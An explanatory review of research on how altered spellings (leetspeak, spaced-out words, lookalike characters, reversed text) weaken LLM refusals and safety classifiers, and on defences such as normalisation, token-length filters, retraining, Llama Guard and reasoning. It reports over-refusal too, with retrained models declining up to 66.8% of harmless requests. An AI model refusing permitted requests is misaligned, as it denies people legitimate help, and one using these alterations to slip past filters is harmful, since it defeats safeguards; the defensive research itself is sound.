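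The tokeniser may still matter. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) studied models that represent a sentence as a vector, many of them from the same families as common classifiers. At the same rate of corruption, random changes to letters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping whole words. Nine models lost accuracy at almost the same rate when words were dropped, but differed more when letters were changed. The standard deviation between them was 2.2% of their average score for dropped words and 14.2% for changed letters.

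Tao and colleagues gave eight pre-trained models from different families the same further training. The spread between the models fell from 14.3% to 2.8% for missing words, but only from 29.7% to 13.0% for changed letters. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to the tokenisers, and found that models with the same tokeniser differed less. However, the models had also been pre-trained differently, and the further training may not have removed the effects of this.

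A controlled test would give identical safety training to models that differ only in their tokenisers, then compare them on altered text. No such test appears to have been published for safety classifiers. The closest work is by Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained fourteen language models. The table groups their results by type of tokeniser and leaves out two models that fit none of the three types. The third column averages the published results, excluding the tests of Unicode styling.

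| Type of tokeniser | Accuracy lost, all changes | Without Unicode styling | English noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (XGLM) | 22% | 23% | 12% |
| WordPiece (mBERT) | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| BPE (ten tokenisers) | 22–27% | 18–25% | 11–19% |

Across all the changes, the Unigram model, XGLM, did slightly better than the WordPiece model. But its advantage on Unicode styling came from NFKC normalisation, not from Unigram, and without those tests the WordPiece model did better. XGLM also did well on English noise, but at least one BPE model did slightly better. Only one Unigram and one WordPiece tokeniser were tested, so even these differences may come from a tokeniser's vocabulary or other settings rather than its type.

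## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A developer can clean up altered text before the model receives it, flag text that looks altered, train the model to refuse it, add a safety classifier, let the model reason before it answers, or change how the tokeniser splits text. Each remedy requires extra computing or training, or makes the model refuse some harmless requests. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so a fall in harmful answers means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. Several published tests don't include that check.

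### Cleaning up the text

If a program turns *w4t3r* back into *water*, the tokeniser outputs the word's usual single token, and refusal should work as it does on plain text. Li and colleagues cleaned up altered requests that had turned the refusal gap negative, and counted how often this restored the refusal signal.

| Model | Leetspeak | Stray capital letters | Spaces inside words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
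| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60% | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77% | 75% | 0% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100% | 80% | 33% | 45% |

The clean-up restored refusal in 60% to 100% of the cases with leetspeak or stray capitals. When words had spaces inside them, it restored refusal in no cases for four of the five models and in 33% of cases for Gemma. Gemma's results for spaces and Llama's for leetspeak and spaces each come from at most three cases, so Gemma's 33% is presumably one case out of three.

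A digit in the middle of a word is easy to spot, and a table of substitutions can reverse most leetspeak. Some cases remain ambiguous because 1 may stand for *i* or *l*, so *f1at* could be *fiat* or *flat*. Inserted spaces are harder to detect. Nearly every sentence contains spaces, so a program has no obvious way to pick out the wrong ones. It needs a dictionary to join *wa* and *ter*, and even with one it can't determine whether *to get her* should be *together*.

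Górski and colleagues had more success with spaces. Their program converts Greek and Cyrillic lookalikes to Latin letters, joins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and reverses leetspeak, but leaves numbers and web addresses alone. The table shows how many of their Polish classifier's labels changed on the 520 altered prompts, with and without this program.

| Alteration | Labels changed, no clean-up | Labels changed, with clean-up |
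|---|---|---|
| Lookalike characters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The program deliberately leaves missing accents as they are. Across all six kinds of alteration, the classifier's average F1 was 0.41 without the clean-up and 0.47 with it, compared with 0.50 on unaltered text. The clean-up recovered about three quarters of the loss, but it could not raise the classifier's performance above its level on unaltered text.

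The better result with spaces may be due to where the spaces were. Letters spaced out one by one form a pattern that a program can recognise, whereas Li and colleagues chose the position of each space separately and often left pieces of several letters. Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop". The program reversed alterations that they had applied themselves, and the classifier's training data included three of the six kinds. The test therefore doesn't show how well the program would work against someone who picks alterations to defeat it. It also doesn't show how often the program garbles harmless text, because all 520 prompts were harmful.

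Neither test covered reversed or upside-down words. Upside-down text should be easy to undo by replacing each character using a lookup table and reversing the order. For reversed text, a program could tokenise the message in both directions and keep the version with more characters per token. This would work better on a sentence than on a single short word, since some short words, such as *net* and *ten*, are common in both directions.

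Unicode normalisation is the only clean-up that some tokenisers already include. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, XGLM was the only model whose tokeniser applies NFKC normalisation. It lost 11% of its accuracy on Unicode styling, compared with an average of 53% across all fourteen models. However, normalisation also prevents XGLM from receiving or writing styled characters faithfully.

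### Filtering by characters per token

A service can also leave the text as it is and flag any message with unusually few characters per token. The tokeniser already splits the text, so the check adds almost no computation. Zychlinski and Kainan separated plain English prompts from fully altered ones with more than 99% accuracy, and they report that the method works on prompts as short as about three tokens.

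About five in six of the prompts in their test set were altered. In ordinary use the share is probably far lower, and this changes what a flag is worth. If π is the share of prompts that someone has altered, s the share of those that the filter flags, and f the share of plain prompts that it flags by mistake, the proportion of flags that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the filter misclassifies 0.5% of altered prompts and 0.5% of plain ones, and one prompt in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags nearly all of the 100 altered ones and about 500 of the 99,900 plain ones, so only one flag in six is correct. The published accuracies imply an error rate of about 0.8% on plain prompts with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and at that rate one flag in nine would be correct. If one prompt in 100 were altered, two flags in three would be correct at the 0.5% error rate.

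Even a correct flag shows only that the text is unusual, not whether it is harmful. Filters based on perplexity have the same weakness. Aswal and Jaiswal found that GPT-2 gave harmless and harmful respelled prompts similar perplexities, so a cut-off would block both. Calculating perplexity also requires running a language model. In Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison with three small models, perplexity separated altered from plain prompts less clearly than characters per token did.

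These error rates would matter less if a flag led to a second check instead of a block. The service could ask the user to retype the message in ordinary spelling, or send the message to a slower and more accurate classifier. The 500 people flagged by mistake would then face a short delay.

A single average can also miss text that is only partly altered. For example, a message of 480 plain characters in 100 tokens averages 4.8 characters per token. Adding a 12-character altered phrase that takes ten tokens lowers the average only to 4.5, which is still far above the dividing value of 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokeniser. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window, which applies the test to every run of, say, five tokens.

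They illustrate the window with one example but give no error rate for it, and it is likely to raise more false alarms. A message of 110 tokens contains 106 windows of five. If one plain window in 1,000 fell below the dividing value, and the windows were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the message would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁶ ≈ 10%.

Neighbouring windows overlap, so the true chance would be somewhat lower, but still much higher than for a single test of the whole message.

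Three typing errors that each add two tokens to a 100-token message lower its average token length only from 4.8 to about 4.5 characters, so the simple filter would not flag the message. The windowed version might, if a window fell on one of the errors. Computer code is harder for both versions, because brackets, short variable names and strings of digits produce many short tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan tested English prompts, so the rate of false alarms for programmers is unknown.

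Other scripts need separate treatment. The filter became much worse at telling altered English from plain text when Zychlinski and Kainan added Chinese and Arabic, which can have few characters per token in ordinary writing. They propose running a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, turning each token back into text by itself, and adding up the lengths:

ratio = (total length of the tokens decoded one by one) / (length of the text).

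For English, the ratio of decoded symbols to characters is 1. 你好吗 has three characters but six tokens, and each token decodes to at least one symbol, often a placeholder for an invalid character, so the ratio is at least 2. A service could use this higher ratio to exempt such text from the filter.

Under the exemption, the filter no longer checks Chinese or Arabic for alterations. Zychlinski and Kainan accept this because they know of no firm evidence that altered text in those scripts gets past safeguards. Upside-down English might also be exempted by accident, since GPT-2's tokeniser may split its phonetic letters into half-letters too. The service would then need a separate rule for it.

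### Retraining on altered requests

If models fail on altered text because refusal training leaves it out, adding altered text to that training should help. Li and colleagues tested this by training 55 versions of their five models. In supervised training, the model learned to copy refusals of harmful requests. In preference training (DPO), it learned to prefer a refusal to a harmful reply the same model had given to an altered request. For the runs that tested altered text, the researchers altered half of the harmful training requests, using the same kinds of alteration as in the later evaluation.

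In a pilot, the researchers trained models on 30,000 preferred responses from a public safety dataset, and the models then refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests. The preferred response in that dataset is the less harmful of two and often answers part of the request. For the main experiment, the researchers wrote explicit refusals and, in many runs, added harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

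They tried up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 harmful requests, so the rates are higher than a single attempt would give. An AI judge assessed the replies and also counted partly harmful answers. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless requests from XSTest, many of which use alarming words innocently. The table shows the runs that used 1,000 examples, half of them harmless, and included altered requests.

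| Model | Harmful answers, before | After preference training | After supervised training | Over-refusal, before | After preference training | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
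| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

Preference training did not increase over-refusal, but it did little to reduce harmful answers. Only Mistral improved by a sizeable amount, and that improvement proved unreliable. When the researchers repeated the training four times on a smaller set, changing only the random numbers used in training, the rates of harmful answers were 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. The average was lower than the 35% measured before training, but one of the four runs was higher. Six further runs on Llama with larger training sets gave rates between 35% and 42%, compared with 37% before training. Qwen-3-4B and Gemma had too few training pairs for a firm conclusion.

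Supervised training sharply reduced harmful answers from Llama and Gemma, but its side effects would make either model almost unusable. Gemma went from refusing 6.0% of harmless requests to refusing 66.8%. Mistral's harmful answers fell by 4.5 percentage points, or nine requests out of 200. Li and colleagues count this as a third success, although they treat differences below 10 points as within the uncertainty of the AI judges. The helpfulness of Mistral's and Gemma's replies to ordinary questions also fell by 0.6 to 0.75 points on a ten-point scale.

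The training seems to have made Llama more likely to refuse requests in general, however they are spelled. The altered examples were apparently not the main reason for the change, since Llama became just as prone to over-refusal (67.6%) when its harmful training requests were all in plain text, and its refusal gap became nearly as hard to turn negative.

To check for this, Li and colleagues ran a paired test on 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. They kept the requests with a positive refusal gap and added spaces inside words until the gap turned negative or they reached a limit. If training has taught the model to recognise harm in split words, the gap should become harder to turn negative for the harmful requests but not for the harmless ones. If it becomes harder for both, the model has just moved towards refusing everything.

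In Gemma, the share of gaps that turned negative fell from 100% to 6% on harmful requests and from 100% to 13% on harmless ones. In Mistral, it fell from 94% to 22% on harmful requests and from 96% to 4% on harmless ones. Both are clear cases of general refusal, and repeating the test with leetspeak gave the same result. Qwen-3-4B came closest to the desired pattern, with the share falling from 79% to 55% on harmful requests and changing little on harmless ones (64% to 67%), but its harmful answers fell by only one point. No preference-trained model showed a general collapse.

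The paired test also has a weakness, because it includes a harmless request only if the request's gap is positive, and training changes which requests qualify. Mistral's published percentages suggest that about 22 of the 50 harmless requests qualified before supervised training and nearly all afterwards, so the figures from before and after training cover different sets of requests. They still point to a general shift, but they make the measurement look more precise than it is.

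This recipe failed, but others might work. Li and colleagues used modest-sized LoRA adapters (rank 16), models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, English requests and mostly no more than 1,000 examples. A developer could use altered text during the full refusal training, with far more data. Li and colleagues also describe altering only harmful requests. Including altered harmless requests with helpful answers could make the model less likely to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of harm.

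Aswal and Jaiswal's method of training only the later layers may have the same hidden cost, since they did not measure over-refusal.

### Separate classifiers and voting

Li and colleagues got their best balance with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. They put it in front of two of the models and returned a fixed refusal whenever it flagged a request.

| Model | Harmful answers, alone | With Llama Guard 3 | Over-refusal, alone | With Llama Guard 3 |
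|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 12.0% |

Harmful answers fell by 27 and 28 points, and over-refusal rose by 0.8 points in both cases. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with the same tokeniser. A model trained only to recognise harmful requests can therefore identify most of these from exactly the same fragments that Llama 3.1 receives. This is further evidence that the way a tokeniser splits a word does not by itself prevent a model from recognising harm.

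The classifier flagged about 95% of all inputs in the experiment. If its misses had been spread evenly, about ten of the 200 versions of each harmful request would have got past it, yet at most one request in ten led to a harmful answer. Either most of the misses involved a few requests, or the main model refused most of what got through. In both cases, the classifier and the main model together were safer than one would expect from the classifier's miss rate.

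The main drawback of Llama Guard 3 is that it is as large as the models it protected, so it roughly doubles the memory needed, although it processes each request only once and outputs a short label. The harmless requests were in ordinary spelling, so it is unknown how often the classifier blocks harmless messages full of typing errors or leetspeak.

Other classifiers may do much worse. Aswal and Jaiswal found that OpenAI's moderation service missed most requests that mixed Hindi with respelled English. False alarm rates also vary widely. Górski and colleagues ran four classifiers on four public sets of Polish text and found that between 3% and 86% of the text labelled harmless was flagged, depending on the classifier and the set. Their own classifier produced the highest figure, partly because the harmless examples in that set contain a lot of swearing. But it also flagged 36% of the harmless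 examples in another set, where another classifier of the same size flagged 7% and detected harmful text better.

Górski and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the choice of cut-off. When they set the cut-offs on a collection with almost no safe text, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Cut-offs from a balanced collection made it usable, but it caught fewer harmful prompts.

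Li and colleagues also tried two methods that need no second model. One of them, Self-Reminder, adds an instruction to answer responsibly. It lowered Llama's harmful answers from 37% to 11%, nearly as far as the classifier did, but raised over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%.

The other, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a request, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the replies. With ten copies, between 4.5% and 20.2% of the requests that a model refused in plain text still led to harmful answers, depending on the model. These rates exclude requests that the model answered even in plain text (nearly half of the 200 for Mistral), so they are not comparable with the classifier's. Over-refusal fell in four of the five models, because occasional mistaken refusals are usually outvoted. The method takes about ten times as much computing as a single reply.

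The votes also show how much spelling matters. For Qwen-2.5-7B, copies of a request that differed only in a few random characters fell into two groups, with average refusal gaps of +8.9 and −0.5.

### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives them a chance to restore the normal spelling of an altered word. Zhuo and colleagues saw models do something similar when they wrote a clean version of a maths problem before solving it. Once the word appears in its usual tokens, later steps can draw on what the model learned from plain requests.

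Li and colleagues gave Qwen-3-4B 200 altered harmful requests with reasoning turned off and again with it turned on. The model gave harmful answers to 11 requests (5.5%) without reasoning and three (1.5%) with it. These numbers are too small to settle the size of the effect. If reasoning made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.8% if all three requests were among the 11, or about 6% if none were.

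The model's reasoning supports the explanation. Among 154 examples, the model explicitly discussed safety in its reasoning in 99% of the refusals, and in the published examples it first spelled the altered words normally. Without reasoning, the model sometimes treated the request as a typing error and gave a partial answer, or failed to understand it.

For models without a built-in reasoning step, the researchers added an instruction to analyse the request first. On 50 altered requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Llama's drop is only three requests and may be chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped. In Maddula's test, GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers, refused nearly all the leetspeak requests. This is consistent with reasoning being helpful, but the test did not include the same model without reasoning.

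Reasoning makes every reply slower and more expensive because the model has to generate extra tokens. Li and colleagues did not report over-refusal with reasoning switched on, so its effect on harmless requests is unclear. Reasoning as a remedy also depends on the model working out the original text correctly, which is less certain when an alteration removes letters than when it only separates them.

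### Random splits in training

A developer can also expose the model to different tokenisations of unaltered text, as BPE-dropout does. Steger and colleagues examined several related methods, including StochasTok, which repeatedly picks a token and replaces it with two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. StochasTok cannot produce every valid split. If the vocabulary contains neither *revol* nor *volution*, for example, it cannot split *revolution* into re + vol + ution, because it would have to produce one of those two tokens first. The researchers therefore added methods that give every split with a given number of pieces an equal chance of being chosen.

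Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on standard tokens, the model was right 94.0% of the time, but its accuracy dropped by 29.8 points when they split the questions into tokens at random. After fine-tuning with one extra split for every two tokens, the drop was only 0.1 to 0.6 points, depending on the method, and accuracy on standard tokens was about the same as before.

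The researchers also searched for the splits most likely to produce a wrong answer. These reduced the normally trained model's accuracy to 6.1%, while a model trained with one of the methods that choose splits evenly was still 69.6% accurate. BPE-dropout led to similar conclusions. The finished models run at the same speed as before because the random splitting happens only in training.

In these experiments, random splits helped more in fine-tuning than in pre-training. Using them only in pre-training gave a very small model only mild protection, while using them in fine-tuning helped even a model with standard pre-training. If the same holds for refusal, developers could add random splits to the refusal training of existing models without changing the tokeniser.

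Random splitting might make refusals more reliable, because it would break up harmful words during refusal training and so provide the kind of example that Li and colleagues think is missing. It would break up harmless requests just as often, so the model could not learn to associate short tokens with refusal. But Steger and colleagues measured only accuracy on questions, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether models trained with BPE-dropout or similar methods refuse more reliably. Random splitting also keeps every letter, so it would not teach a model that *4* can stand for *a*.

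No one appears to have tested refusal in models with Unigram tokenisers either, and Unigram shows no consistent advantage in the results for classifiers.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes has no merges for an altered word to break, but it must process longer sequences, because English text has at least four times as many bytes as ordinary tokens. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shortens these sequences inside the model. A small network combines the bytes into patches, a large network processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes.

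Minixhofer and colleagues avoid training a byte-level model from scratch. They start from an existing model with an ordinary tokeniser, train the byte version to reproduce its behaviour, and then train all the parts together. The conversion used 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. The larger model, Bolmo 7B, has about 4.5% more parameters than its source model. It is competitive with the source model on standard benchmarks and much better at questions about individual characters. But they noted in December 2025 that all leading language models still used words or parts of words as tokens.

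Another approach trains a model mostly on compressed text but runs it on bytes. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, such a model solved as many programming tasks as one with an ordinary tokeniser, and it scored 19.1% for robustness to altered prompts, slightly higher than the purely byte-level model. A model can therefore run on bytes without the loss of ordinary ability seen in the purely byte-level model.

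Neither work tested refusal, and the design of *Bolmo* suggests that reading bytes would not fully remove the problem. For each byte, the model finds the longest ordinary token that ends there and adds that token's vector to the byte's own. At the end of *water*, the token could be the whole word, while at the end of *w4t3r* it would be a much shorter piece. An altered word may also be split into different patches. A converted model could therefore keep some of its source model's dependence on familiar spellings, as well as any gaps in the source model's refusal training.
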